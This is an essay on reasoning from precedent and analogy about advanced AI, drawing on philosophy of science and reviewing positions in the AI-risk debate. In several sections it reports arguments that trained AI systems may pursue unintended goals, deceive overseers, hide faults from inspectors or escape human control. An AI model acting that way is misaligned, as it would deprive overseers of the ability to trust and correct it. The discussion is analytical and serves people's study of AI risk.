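The Institute for Law & AI review lists 55 analogies that people have used for AI. Some describe what AI is, such as software, a brain or an alien. Others describe how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what harm it might do. AI has no precedents if it's an alien, but if it's a pattern-matcher, its precedents include spam filters and the machines that read addresses on envelopes.

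The choice can have legal consequences. In lawsuits over AI image generators, the plaintiffs called the software a sophisticated collage tool that contains compressed copies of its training images. Critics replied that the models don't store such copies, and compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The collage description makes copyright infringement look likely, while the inspector description suggests that copyright law doesn't cover the training, or that the training is fair use. Whether the models contain copies is a factual question, but a court also has to decide which facts about the software matter.

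Adding detail to a description makes precedents rarer. Many countries have held elections, fewer have held one during a war, and only one held a particular election on a particular day. With enough detail, every event is unique. Some people have concluded from this that general laws are no use in history. In a 1942 essay quoted in *Hempel after 70 years* (2012), the philosopher Carl Hempel granted that some historians are mainly interested in particular events, but denied that historical research can do without general laws.

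*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) points out that events in physics are unique too, yet general laws still apply to them. Rubbing two particular sticks together this morning is a unique event, but the sticks will still get warm, because friction produces heat. For the law to apply, only the friction has to recur, not the whole event. So AI's uniqueness under a full description can't be a reason to ignore precedents, since everything that people have successfully predicted from precedents was unique in the same way.

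In *Uniqueness and Historical Laws*, Fales argues against Hempel that historical events are unique in a nontrivial sense, so Hempel's model of explanation doesn't fit them. Even if that's right, it gives little support to the claim that AI is special, because it would apply equally to the French Revolution. Hempel's model also requires more than an argument from precedent does, since it derives an event from general laws, whereas a precedent only has to change the event's probability.

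### Similarity and points of view

Similarity also depends on what we're interested in, which is a problem for the suggestion that AI is unprecedented because it isn't similar enough to anything in the past. Karl Popper, another philosopher of science, illustrated this with a set of simple shapes, some of which look alike in shading and others in outline or size. He concluded that similarity always presupposes a point of view, and that with a little ingenuity we can find one from which all the things in any finite set are alike. Popper was attacking the idea that people learn laws just by noticing repetitions, because he thought they need an interest or an expectation before they can notice one.

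The philosopher Nelson Goodman was even more critical of similarity, calling it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He imagines three glasses: one of water, one of hydrochloric acid, and one of water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. Most people would say that the two colourless liquids are most alike, but a thirsty person should group the two glasses of water together.

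Goodman also considers the principle that the future will be like the past. He is confident that it will be, but not sure in what way. If several measurements lie on a straight line, they also lie on countless curves, so wherever the next measurement falls, some line or curve will pass through it and all the earlier ones. Hanson's growth record has this problem, since steady growth and a jump to a faster growth mode would both be like the past.

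Goodman concludes that once we've named the property two things share, calling them similar adds nothing. This suggests that the debate about AI would improve if people named the property they have in mind. For example, someone could claim that AI, like electricity, will raise productivity only after firms reorganise their work, rather than just that AI is like electricity. Other people could then look for evidence for or against that claim. They'd need at least a partial theory of why electrification was slow because, as Goodman points out, we can't tell whether an experiment repeats an earlier one until we have some theory of what it tests.

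### The reference class problem

The same difficulty affects probabilities. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. The two frequencies are consistent, but the first gives his doctor a reason to keep him away from Madeira, and the second gives a reason to send him there.

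In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Alan Hájek describes the reference class problem. We want the probability of a single event, but the event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. Hájek argues that this problem arises in some form for all the main theories of probability, not just for those that define it as frequency, as people often assume, unless a theory hardly restricts what anyone may believe. He suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic. A patient can then have one chance of recovery given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, without contradiction, but his doctor still has to decide which to act on.

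With more data, the doctor could look up English people with tuberculosis. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* concludes that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. A hospital that predicts the recovery of 100,000 patients can check whether its predictions are right on average for English patients, for patients with tuberculosis, and for English patients with tuberculosis. Nobody can run that check on a prediction about how advanced AI turns out, because there will be only one result, and we don't have it yet.

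### The ugly duckling theorem

We can't measure AI's novelty by listing all its properties and counting how many it shares with each past case, unless some properties count for more than others. This follows from a theorem that the information theorist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s. It is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that, if all properties count equally, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

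Suppose we have four items, the printing press, electricity, human evolution and advanced AI, and count membership in each possible group of them as a property. Each item is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groups, including the empty one. Four of these groups contain both AI and the printing press, because only the other two items are free to be in or out (2 × 2 = 4). The same calculation applies to every other pair.

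| Pair | Groups that contain both |
|---|---|
| AI and the printing press | These two alone; with electricity; with human evolution; all four items |
| AI and electricity | These two alone; with the printing press; with human evolution; all four items |
| AI and human evolution | These two alone; with the printing press; with electricity; all four items |

With n items there are 2ⁿ groups, and any two items belong together to 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Goodman gives the same count for pairs, though he leaves out the empty group. Counting differences doesn't help either, because for every pair of our four items, exactly 8 groups contain one item but not the other.

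An obvious reply is that most of these groups are silly. No one needs a word for the class that contains the printing press, human evolution and AI but not electricity. If we list only sensible properties, the counts can differ. But then the result depends on the list, even when two lists contain the same information. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that advanced AI pursues goals:

| | People made it | It pursues goals | Both or neither |
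|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Yes | No | No |
| Humans | No | Yes | No |
| Advanced AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who uses only "people made it" and "it pursues goals" finds that AI shares one answer with the printing press and one with humans, so it's equally similar to both. Someone who uses only "it pursues goals" and "both or neither" finds that AI shares one answer with humans and none with the printing press. The second person has left nothing out, because anyone who knows those two answers can work out whether people made the thing.

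Counting shared properties therefore can't make AI more or less novel. People have to give some properties more weight. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a formula in 1977 that makes room for this:

s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A and B are the features of the two things, f measures how much a set of features matters, θ weights the features they share, and α and β weight the features that only one of them has. The formula gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen the weights, and the choice depends on the question, so no single answer is the real similarity between AI and the past. If the question is how quickly firms will adopt AI, the cost of retraining staff should get a lot of weight, and AI may come out close to electricity. If the question is whether AI will hide its faults from inspectors, its ability to deceive matters much more, and AI may come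 out closer to a dishonest employee.

### Testing the total novelty claim

Few people say outright that no past case bears on any question about advanced AI, but some come close. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022) lists apparent regularities in the history of inventions, such as that the first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use, and that improvement is very fast after that. Korzekwa hadn't checked these patterns rigorously, but thought they probably held often enough to be useful, and outlined how AI would develop if it followed them. In a forum discussion of arguments like this, one commenter answered that the only lesson of history is not to learn lessons from it, especially about something as freaky and unprecedented as human-level AI. Another participant agreed that such AI is unprecedented, but thought it was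 pretty wild to claim that we shouldn't learn from history.

The commenter explained that we have no past experience of developing human-level AI. This is true but trivial, since nobody had experience of developing tractors before the first one. The commenter even said that this lack is inherent to new technologies. If it made history useless, history would have been useless for every invention so far, and Korzekwa's patterns could not have held for any of them.

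The same commenter makes a better argument, that people can draw any lesson they like from history by choosing the technology, the period and the measure. They can cite the Wright brothers to argue that experts are too cautious, or the lack of flying cars to argue that enthusiasts are too hopeful. This is a good criticism of careless comparisons, but it applies as much to careless claims of novelty, because people can also make AI look as new as they like by choosing how to describe it.

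The commenter recommends studying physics instead. In the early twentieth century, measurements of atomic masses would have been a better guide to nuclear weapons than the rate at which ordinary explosives were improving. When uranium splits, the pieces weigh about a thousandth less than the original atoms. A kilogram that split completely would lose about a gram, which by E = mc² is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹³ joules, roughly 20 million times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. Physicists couldn't tell from the masses alone whether anyone could start a chain reaction, which they learned only in 1939, but the masses did show how much energy splitting atoms could release.

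That is good advice, but it contradicts the total claim. Physicists measured those masses in uranium that already existed, and expected future uranium to behave the same way. The commenter rejects one kind of past evidence, the history of inventions, in favour of another. So the remark is false if taken literally, and the commenter doesn't seem to believe it.

Hempel and Oppenheim use the atomic bomb for the same purpose. They also mention Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 used patterns among the known elements to correctly predict the existence of germanium, which was discovered in 1886, and several of its properties. The philosopher C. D. Broad had claimed that we can learn the chemical properties of a compound such as silver chloride only by studying samples of it, and that looking for a general law is useless. Hempel and Oppenheim reply that the periodic table had already made predictions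 of this sort possible.

They suspect that people who think something is absolutely unpredictable have forgotten to ask which theories and facts they're allowed to use. Someone who knows only the weights of hydrogen and oxygen atoms couldn't predict that water is transparent. But one property of hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid when it combines with oxygen in the right way, and anyone who includes this in the description of hydrogen can easily predict that water is transparent. Likewise, "nobody could predict what advanced AI will do" might mean that nobody could predict it from today's theories. That may be true of many things it will do, but new research could change that.

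Some writers use history to argue that the course of a new technology is unpredictable. Timmerman Report's *Learning From History How to Think About the Technology of the Moment* (2023) claims, based on earlier technologies, that at first nobody has any real idea how a technology will develop. Thomas Edison, for instance, thought people might use his phonograph to record wills. In an interview with The Bowdoin Orient (2026), a professor who teaches a class on the nuclear age makes the point more mildly, saying he hesitates to make predictions about AI because history often turns out in ways people don't expect.

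These are arguments from precedent:

1. Past technologies developed in ways that people failed to foresee.
2. AI is a new technology of the same general kind.
3. So AI will probably develop in ways that people fail to foresee.

Someone who uses this argument can't also hold that no past case is evidence about AI, because then step 1 would give no support to step 3. The argument is fine without that claim, which the professor doesn't make. A person who has often misjudged distances in fog can sensibly expect to misjudge the next one. The argument still needs as much care as any other argument from precedent. Edison's mistake about wills is memorable, but to find out how unpredictable technology is, we'd also have to count the successful forecasts.

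A determined objector could assume, for the sake of argument, that precedents are evidence. The long record of failed forecasts would then be evidence that precedents don't work, so they aren't evidence after all. The form of this argument is valid, since people often disprove an assumption by showing that it leads to its own denial. But the record isn't nearly bad enough. If forecasters who use precedents are wrong 70% of the time about questions with ten possible answers, they're still right three times as often as they would be by guessing at random. To reach the total claim, the objector would have to show that precedents never improve a forecast, and the case of germanium refutes that.

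### Outside the observed range

"Unprecedented" does have a clear and useful meaning if it comes with a question. AI is unprecedented relative to a question when:

1. we know, or have good reason to think, that some variable affects the answer, and
2. AI's value for that variable is outside the range of the past cases.

For example, the share of all work that machines do better and more cheaply than people probably affects whether people who lose their jobs to AI will find others at similar pay. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were in farming, and today fewer than 2% are. Machines took over most of the farm work, but the farm workers' children and grandchildren found jobs in factories, shops and offices, partly because there was a lot of work that machines couldn't do.

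To illustrate the definition with invented figures, suppose that in each past case machines took over between 5% and 40% of a country's work within a generation, and employment always recovered. If AI takes over 30% of the work, the record is a reasonable guide. If it takes over 95%, this is outside the range. Employment might recover whatever the share, or it might recover only up to about 60% and collapse beyond that. Both theories fit every past case, so we'd need to know more about how labour markets work to choose between them. For instance, people might still find jobs even if machines were better at everything, as long as there weren't enough machines to do it all, though the pay could be poor.

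This is a local novelty claim, because it specifies a feature of AI and an inference that the feature undermines. The same AI system may be well within the observed range for other questions, such as whether workers who lose their jobs will ask politicians for protection. The claim also depends on what AI can do. "A technology that replaces some labour" and "a machine that outthinks its makers in every field" describe different levels of capability, so we can't choose freely between them, and people can try to measure which level AI has reached.

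The variable must affect the answer, because almost any new case will fall outside the earlier range on some variable. Suppose there are ten past cases and a new one that comes from exactly the same process. On any single variable, the new case has a 2 in 11 chance of being the highest or lowest of the eleven. Across 20 unrelated variables, the chance that it falls outside the earlier range on at least one is 1 − (9/11)²⁰, or about 98%. If falling outside the range on any variable were enough to make a case unprecedented, the word would be trivial again.

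The evidence that a variable matters usually comes from past cases too. We suspect that the share of work matters because we know where the farm workers' families went. A person who calls AI unprecedented in this sense therefore relies on precedents to show which differences matter, and can't consistently add that no precedent is evidence. They could call AI unprecedented on every important question, but they'd have to find a relevant variable for each.

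Something can be outside the range of past cases and still be predictable. The first atomic bomb far exceeded earlier explosives in energy per kilogram, but physicists had a well-tested theory that applied to it. Extending a result beyond the range of past cases requires such a theory, or at least a reason to think the same causes will still operate.

Forecasts can also fail inside the range, because people may be wrong about which variables matter. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, to contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It contributed a great deal, which is the main reason they underestimated the explosion so badly. If someone had asked them beforehand whether the amount of lithium-7 was unusual, they would probably have said it didn't matter.

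### Whether some properties are more natural

Some philosophers would say that this makes novelty depend too much on us. Blue is more similar to purple than to yellow, and this doesn't seem to depend on anyone's interests, even if we can invent strange properties that blue shares with yellow and not with purple. David Lewis argued in the 1980s that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that sharing natural properties makes things genuinely similar. If he's right, we shouldn't give every grouping in the ugly duckling theorem the same weight, and AI could be more novel than a smartphone whatever we call them.

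Goodman's best-known puzzle shows why people want such a distinction. Something is "grue" if it is green and has been examined before 2030, or if it is blue and has not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same record seems to support predicting that emeralds first examined after 2030 will be green and also that they will be blue. Quine (1969) answers that green emeralds form a kind, because they are more similar to each other than grue ones would be. But he finds it remarkable how hard it is to make scientific sense of similarity in general. He thinks a mature science eventually replaces it with something more specific, as chemists do when they compare substances by what they are made of.

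Objective naturalness would preserve part of the ordinary idea that AI is new. It would give us a principled reason to ignore "both or neither" in the table of humans, AI and the printing press, as well as the class of things with short names. It might also give meaning to the claim that advanced AI is, overall, less like anything before it than electricity was.

It wouldn't settle which precedent to use, though. "General-purpose technology" and "more capable than the dominant species" are both fairly reasonable descriptions, and it's hard to believe that one is natural and the other is a trick like "grue". Philosophers' usual examples of perfectly natural properties, such as mass and electric charge, are also very different from the properties in the dispute about AI.

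Overall similarity can be a poor guide even when it's real. A whale is more closely related to a cow than to a shark and shares more of its anatomy with the cow. The cow helps us predict that a whale breathes air and feeds its young on milk, but the shark is the better precedent for what shape lets a large animal swim fast. Similarly, AI could be objectively more different from electricity than any earlier technology was, and electricity could still be the best guide to how long firms will take to use AI well.

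## Which precedents each side rejects and which it keeps

Most people who say that AI is too new for their opponents' precedents rely on precedents of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the record of harmless inventions but argue from human evolution. Narayanan and Kapoor find no reference class for extinction from AI but use the electrification of factories to predict how AI will spread. This needn't be inconsistent. A doctor can trust a mouse study of an antibiotic and ignore a mouse study of an antidepressant, because mice get infections much as people do but can't report how they feel. Choosing among precedents becomes special pleading when someone rejects one for a reason that applies just as well to another they keep.

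### A rule for choosing precedents

Someone who rejects one precedent and keeps another should:

1. name the feature that disqualifies the rejected precedent, and explain how it breaks the inference to AI;
2. name it before checking which precedents it would remove;
3. show that the feature is absent from the precedent they keep, or that it doesn't affect the inference there.

Step 2 matters because every past case differs from AI in many ways. If a debate has two reassuring precedents and two alarming ones, and any given feature has an even chance of disqualifying each, the chance that a feature removes both reassuring precedents and neither alarming one is 1 in 16. But someone who looks through 20 unrelated features afterwards has about a 72% chance (1 − (15/16)²⁰) of finding at least one that does so, and can then present it as the difference that matters.

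This debate is old enough that anyone choosing a feature by which to judge precedents already has some idea which conclusion it supports. The next best thing to choosing blind is to apply the feature to every precedent in the discussion, including one's own.

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one commenter tells a doubter that his argument against an international agreement on AI would rule out all arms control treaties, many of which exist. Another replies that the great powers built their nuclear, chemical and biological weapons before agreeing to limits, whereas here they would be agreeing not to start. This difference can guide a search for better precedents, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons from orbit before either superpower had stationed any there. It's still a modest precedent, because bombs in orbit offered little advantage over missiles on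 the ground.

### Five positions

| Who | Precedent rejected | Reason | Precedent kept | Does the reason remove it too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The safe record of past technologies | People survived the failures and tried again, and the technologies didn't resist their overseers | Human evolution; failures of space probes, reactors and computer security | No, as long as these only illustrate how things go wrong |
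| Narayanan and Kapoor | Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, as guides to extinction from AI | They reveal nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it | Electrification, for the speed of adoption; steamboats and mines, for safety | Not electrification. It does remove steamboats and mines as evidence that people will keep control |
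| Cowen | None by name; he rejects long-run forecasts | Nobody can foresee what a radical new technology will do | Fire and printing, as risks worth taking | Largely, because he uses them to expect more good than harm from AI |
| Alexander | The record of inventions that didn't kill everyone | Cowen gives no reason to prefer it to other records | Species displaced by more intelligent ones | Yes, but he offers it mainly to show that the choice is arbitrary |
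| LeCun | Intelligent species that dominate others | Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, and AI doesn't evolve that way | Aviation, which became safer as it developed | No |

LeCun gave this reason in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. The reason passes the test because aircraft didn't evolve either. LeCun is therefore consistent, but he still has to answer the pessimists' argument about having no second attempt.

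Alexander's position is also consistent, but it means neither record can support his 33% estimate. The positions of Yudkowsky and Soares and of Narayanan and Kapoor take longer to assess.

### Human evolution and AI training

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from evolution goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection shaped humans for one result, which was leaving descendants.
2. Humans came to want things that used to go along with that result, such as sex and sweet food.
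3. Once they had the technology, they pursued those things in ways that no longer served it, for example by using contraception.
4. AI training also rewards outward behaviour, without specifying what the system will want.
5. So an AI system that behaves well in training may want something else once it's more capable.

Soares uses the food example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but people with the same taste later invented Oreos. He expects small deviations in a weak AI to become large ones in a smarter AI.

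The reasons for setting aside past technologies don't affect this argument, because nobody cites evolution as a case of people managing a danger. But Yudkowsky and Soares also reject a different inference from evolution, that because it made humans capable of kindness, developers could perhaps make AI kind by training it in simulated tribes. *Human Values Are Contingent*, in their book's online supplement, calls human kindness a "glorious accident". Early humans may have predicted other people's behavior by using their own brains as templates, which would explain why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe.

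Another page of the supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, explains why they don't expect this to happen again. The results of natural selection had to fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes. That left no room for a complete guide to lying, so genes for real friendliness were a simple way to make animals that looked friendly. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its output. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than a thousand times the size of the genome, so the model can store a huge number of ways to sound friendly without needing real friendliness as a shortcut.

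Yudkowsky and Soares reject evolution as a precedent for kind AI but keep it as a precedent for AI with unintended goals, although gradient descent differs from natural selection in both cases. Their best defence is that predicting kindness requires a closer similarity between the two processes than predicting unintended goals does. Similarly, someone who loses a raffle can reasonably expect to lose the next one, even if the organisers run it differently, but someone who wins shouldn't expect to win again.

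The lottery comparison works only if an AI that wants what its developers intend is as rare as a winning ticket, which is the point in dispute. The difference in storage could also weaken the argument from evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares keep. Evolution may have failed to make people care about spreading their genes partly because it could encode so little, and because no early human had the concept of a gene. A large language model, by contrast, was trained on a great deal of text about what people want from it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, so it can understand friendliness without being friendly. That's a reasonable reply, but it's about AI training and doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

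Evolution can therefore be defended as an illustration of a mechanism that is argued for separately, because one case is enough to show that strong selection for one result can produce minds that want something else. But one case can't establish how often this happens, so the certainty in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has to come from the separate argument.

Relying more heavily on evolution as a precedent raises another difficulty. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Robin Hanson paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. But that would also apply to our own descendants, who will live in circumstances that natural selection never prepared them for. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that descendants will have human brains, but then their argument depends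 on how AI minds differ from ours as well as on the general lesson of evolution.

### Breeding and learning as alternatives

Paul Christiano considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for AI training because people can deliberately shape the training. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks that humans bred for friendliness and accepting correction would probably keep those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the process carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar proposal.

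Breeding is closer to training in one important way, since a breeder chooses the goal and checks the results. But a sheepdog can't work out what its breeder is testing for and fake it until it has bred. A pessimist who worries about AI deceiving its overseers can reject the reassuring part of this precedent for the same reason they can reject the safety record of boilers. Christiano's version of the precedent allows for an eventual breakdown, so he and Yudkowsky disagree largely about when it would come.

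Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution differs from AI training in another way. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behaviour doesn't. Human abilities grew very quickly compared with those of other animals. But when a generation of animals dies, nearly everything it learned over billions of steps is lost, and natural selection changes the next generation only slightly. Humans avoided much of that loss by teaching each other. AI developers don't erase what a model has learned after every small adjustment, so they have no similar loss to avoid.

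Pope's objection is a good local novelty claim because it rules out one inference and explains why. It doesn't show that AI will improve gradually, because a jump could have another cause. Pope makes a separate argument about unintended goals, which is that ancient and modern humans are separate training runs because each person learns from rewards throughout life. Someone who grows up with ice cream is still learning when they encounter it, so their tastes are poor evidence about how a trained AI will behave after release.

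### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the safe record of past technologies as a precedent because people survived the failures and could try again. The same is true of all their own engineering precedents, but that doesn't matter here because they use these cases to show how projects fail, rather than how people recover.

*Why is AI alignment a hard problem?* explains the comparison with space probes. Engineers can send a probe new software, but they can't fix a fault that cuts off communication. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Engineers could only approximate the Martian atmosphere in their tests. Adler adds that NASA could pay for another attempt, but nobody could try again after losing control of a superintelligence. This difference doesn't help a skeptic,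 because a difference weakens a warning only if it makes the bad outcome less likely or less severe, and this one makes AI the worse case.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Boaz Barak's complaint that the book leaves out successful spacecraft matters once anyone uses the failures to estimate how likely failure is. By 2021 NASA had sent ten landers to Mars, leaving aside two small probes lost with the Mars Polar Lander. Nine worked, including Viking 1 in 1976, the first to try. The Soviet landers of the early 1970s crashed, missed the planet or stopped transmitting soon after they arrived. So being unable to make repairs doesn't by itself make failure likely. Much depends on how well the engineers understand what they're building, and Adler says that AI companies are "still practicing alchemy" when they try to give their systems particular goals. If he's right, that lack of understanding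 is a better reason for pessimism than the loss of the Polar Lander.

The comparison with nuclear reactors is about speed and narrow margins. When uranium-235 splits, more than 99% of the neutrons come out almost at once, but about 0.65% appear seconds or even a minute later. If each round of splitting causes 1.001 times as many splits in the next, the reaction can't keep growing without the late neutrons, so it grows slowly enough for operators to respond. Above about 1.0065, the immediate neutrons are enough to sustain growth, and the reaction can grow far too fast for anyone to stop. At Chernobyl in 1986, the power surged within seconds. Self-improving AI might have a similar threshold, but the behavior of uranium can't show that it does. Physicists knew about the late neutrons before they built the first reactor in 1942 and relied on them to control it, so reactors are also a precedent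 for managing a narrow margin.

Computer security illustrates the danger of an intelligent opponent, who will look for the one case a programmer forgot. *Why is AI alignment a hard problem?* acknowledges that an AI system isn't an adversary if everything goes right. The precedent is therefore relevant to what happens if developers give a system the wrong goals, but it isn't evidence that they will.

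### Electrification without a reference class for extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the industrial revolution, which people have used as a reference class for the economic transformation AI might bring. But a year later, they based their own account of that transformation on the electrification of factories, which historians often count as part of the second industrial revolution.

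The best defence of the two essays is that they answer different questions. The first rejects the industrial revolution as a guide to the risk of extinction. The second is about how long firms take to reorganise around a new technology. Electrification is relevant to the second question because firms that adopt AI also have to retrain staff and replace old methods.

The defence succeeds for the speed of adoption. The essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute doesn't quantify probabilities, but it describes what its authors see as the median outcome. A median is the middle of a range, so they must think AI is about equally likely to transform the economy faster or more slowly than they describe. That is a rough probability judgment, based partly on precedent. They can consistently make it while rejecting extinction estimates, because many technologies have spread through an economy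 and none has caused human extinction.

The defence is less successful when Narayanan and Kapoor move from adoption to safety. The same essay argues that treating AI as a normal technology leads to fundamentally different conclusions about how to reduce its risks, including misalignment. But if an AI system could do serious harm from its developer's laboratory, before anyone had redesigned a factory to use it, slow adoption elsewhere would give people little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor give causal arguments that people will stay in control, but electrification doesn't support those arguments.

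Steamboats and mines have a similar limit as precedents. We can learn no more from them about losing control of a superintelligence than from the deadly accidents that Narayanan and Kapoor rejected in 2024. Nobody needs a precedent for controlling a superintelligence if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the idea is incoherent, but steamboats and mines don't provide one if that view is wrong.

### Doing without analogies

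Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded the company Mechanize, thinks people should largely stop using analogies to argue about AI risk. His essay *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024) lists ten, including comparisons to an alien species, the sorcerer's apprentice and nuclear war. Most come from people who worry about AI. He complains that people choose them for the image they create. For example, the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared developing AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming now but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever.

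Cotra rejects the comparison with Google Maps because programmers designed what it does and wrote the code for it, whereas nobody produces modern AI that way. That reason is consistent with comparing AI to chimpanzees, since nobody writes code for them. But it is equally consistent with comparing AI to golden retrievers, so it can't justify choosing one animal over the other. A commenter suggests always pairing an analogy with a plausible alternative and saying where AI lies between them, which works well here. Both animals are friendly when young, but people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with humans, so researchers can usefully investigate whether AI training resembles that breeding.

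Barnett accepts analogies for explaining an idea or conveying a picture. But he says that anyone who wants a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar cases, should look for all the relevant cases instead of the ones that suit them. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, which collects comparisons for other people to use, refers readers to his essay for this warning.

His list leaves out one use, which is to show that an argument has a bad form. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander defends a parody in which someone argues that because climate change is already contributing to hurricanes, we needn't worry about famine in 2100. This is obviously a bad argument, and dismissing future dangers from AI because AI is already doing harm is bad in the same way. A reader objects that later climate change is the same process accelerated, while today's AI may never lead to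 superintelligence. That would be a good objection if Alexander were using the climate to predict superintelligence, but he only needs the two arguments to share a form.

Barnett expects AI systems to grow up within our society, share many of our concepts because they learn from our data, and become friends to hundreds of millions of people. He calls this a relatively simple extension of what was happening in 2024, and says it is a picture, not an argument. One commenter thinks the picture is reassuring because it evokes the way people raise children. Even without that association, it relies on earlier AI systems as precedents. Those systems are much closer to advanced AI than chimpanzees are, but someone still has to argue that what made them helpful will keep working in systems more capable than the people who inspect them.

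*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Barnett and his co-founders Erdil and Besiroglu, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for not being filled with the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. The criticism is fair about the book's analogies, but it also applies to Barnett's own picture, since he admitted in 2024 that he hadn't yet offered a detailed model.

Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about analogies in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI might be a tool for giving advice, like Google Maps. Yudkowsky answered that there are unlimited analogies and everyone has a favourite. He preferred to discuss a particular design and ask what would happen if someone built it. A commenter joked that he had won the argument over reference classes by placing AI in the class of things best understood without them.

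But Yudkowsky used a precedent in the same reply. He said that Google Maps was far simpler than a brain, and that people would have much more trouble working out why the winning Netflix Prize entry, a blend of 107 algorithms, recommended a film. That entry was also far simpler than a brain, but this difference supports his argument, because a more complicated system would probably be even harder to understand. Karnofsky suspected that the entry's builders had good tools for seeing why it made its recommendations, and someone could have checked this by asking them.

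## Does rejecting every precedent leave ignorance or a conclusion?

Choosing precedents fairly is hard, so someone might decide to reject them all, including their own. They would still have some belief about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. A simple formula shows what happens to that belief:

credence = w × (value from precedent) + (1 − w) × (prior)

A credence is the probability someone gives to a claim. The value from precedent is what that probability would be if they relied on the precedent completely, and the prior is what it was before they took the precedent into account. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much they trust the precedent as a guide to AI. The more novel they think AI is, the lower w should be.

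Suppose someone's prior is 10%. The record of harmless inventions suggests a risk of 0.1%, and the record of displaced species suggests 50%.

| Weight on the precedent | Credence with the reassuring precedent | Credence with the alarming precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI is just like the past cases) | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.4 | About 6% | 26% |
| 0 (the total novelty claim) | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, the prior contributes 6 percentage points to both figures. The reassuring precedent adds 0.04 points and the alarming one adds 20. Novelty therefore moves an estimate towards the prior, so learning how new AI is should make people more worried if they had relied on harmless inventions and less worried if they had relied on displaced species.

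If two people share a prior, the gap between their credences is w times the gap between their precedents. As w falls to zero, the gap between their credences shrinks from 49.9 points to about 20 and then to nothing. So if two people reject every precedent and still disagree, they must have different priors or some other evidence.

The formula also limits how far a safe record can lower a skeptic's estimate of the risk. Someone with a 10% prior must give the reassuring precedent a weight of at least 91% to get below 1%, which is a lot of weight to put on technologies like ploughs and telephones. A skeptic who thinks AI is very novel and also thinks the risk is tiny must have started with a tiny prior.

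We can interpret w as the chance that whatever produced the past outcome will also operate with AI. Another way to combine the two numbers, averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights, gives about 1.7% and 21% instead of 6% and 26%. Both results still lie between the precedent and the prior.

A reason for distrusting a precedent can also be evidence about AI. If someone stops relying on the safety record of boilers because AI might hide its faults, she should probably fall back on a prior above 10%, since hidden faults are dangerous. This applies to local novelty claims, which name a feature of AI, but someone who says only that AI is unlike anything before it has given no reason to raise or lower the prior.

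### Indifference

People usually get their priors from precedents. For example, a doctor who hasn't yet examined a patient estimates the chance of a disease from how common it is. Someone who claims that no precedent applies to AI can't do this and needs another source for their prior.

An old suggestion is the principle of indifference, which assigns each of k possibilities a probability of 1/k if exactly one of them must be true and nothing we know makes any of them more plausible than the others. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) traces the principle to the mathematician Jakob Bernoulli and its present name to the economist John Maynard Keynes.

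The trouble is deciding what k is. If the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the risk is 50%. If someone lists ten outcomes and only one is a catastrophe, it's 10%, and with a hundred outcomes it's 1%. These people could know exactly the same things about AI. With a weight of 0.4 on the precedent, their lists make a large difference:

| Number of outcomes listed | Prior | With the reassuring precedent | With the alarming precedent |
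|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 21% |

Measurable quantities have the same problem. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. We know nothing else about the factory, and we want to know the chance that the next cube's sides are shorter than 1 metre.

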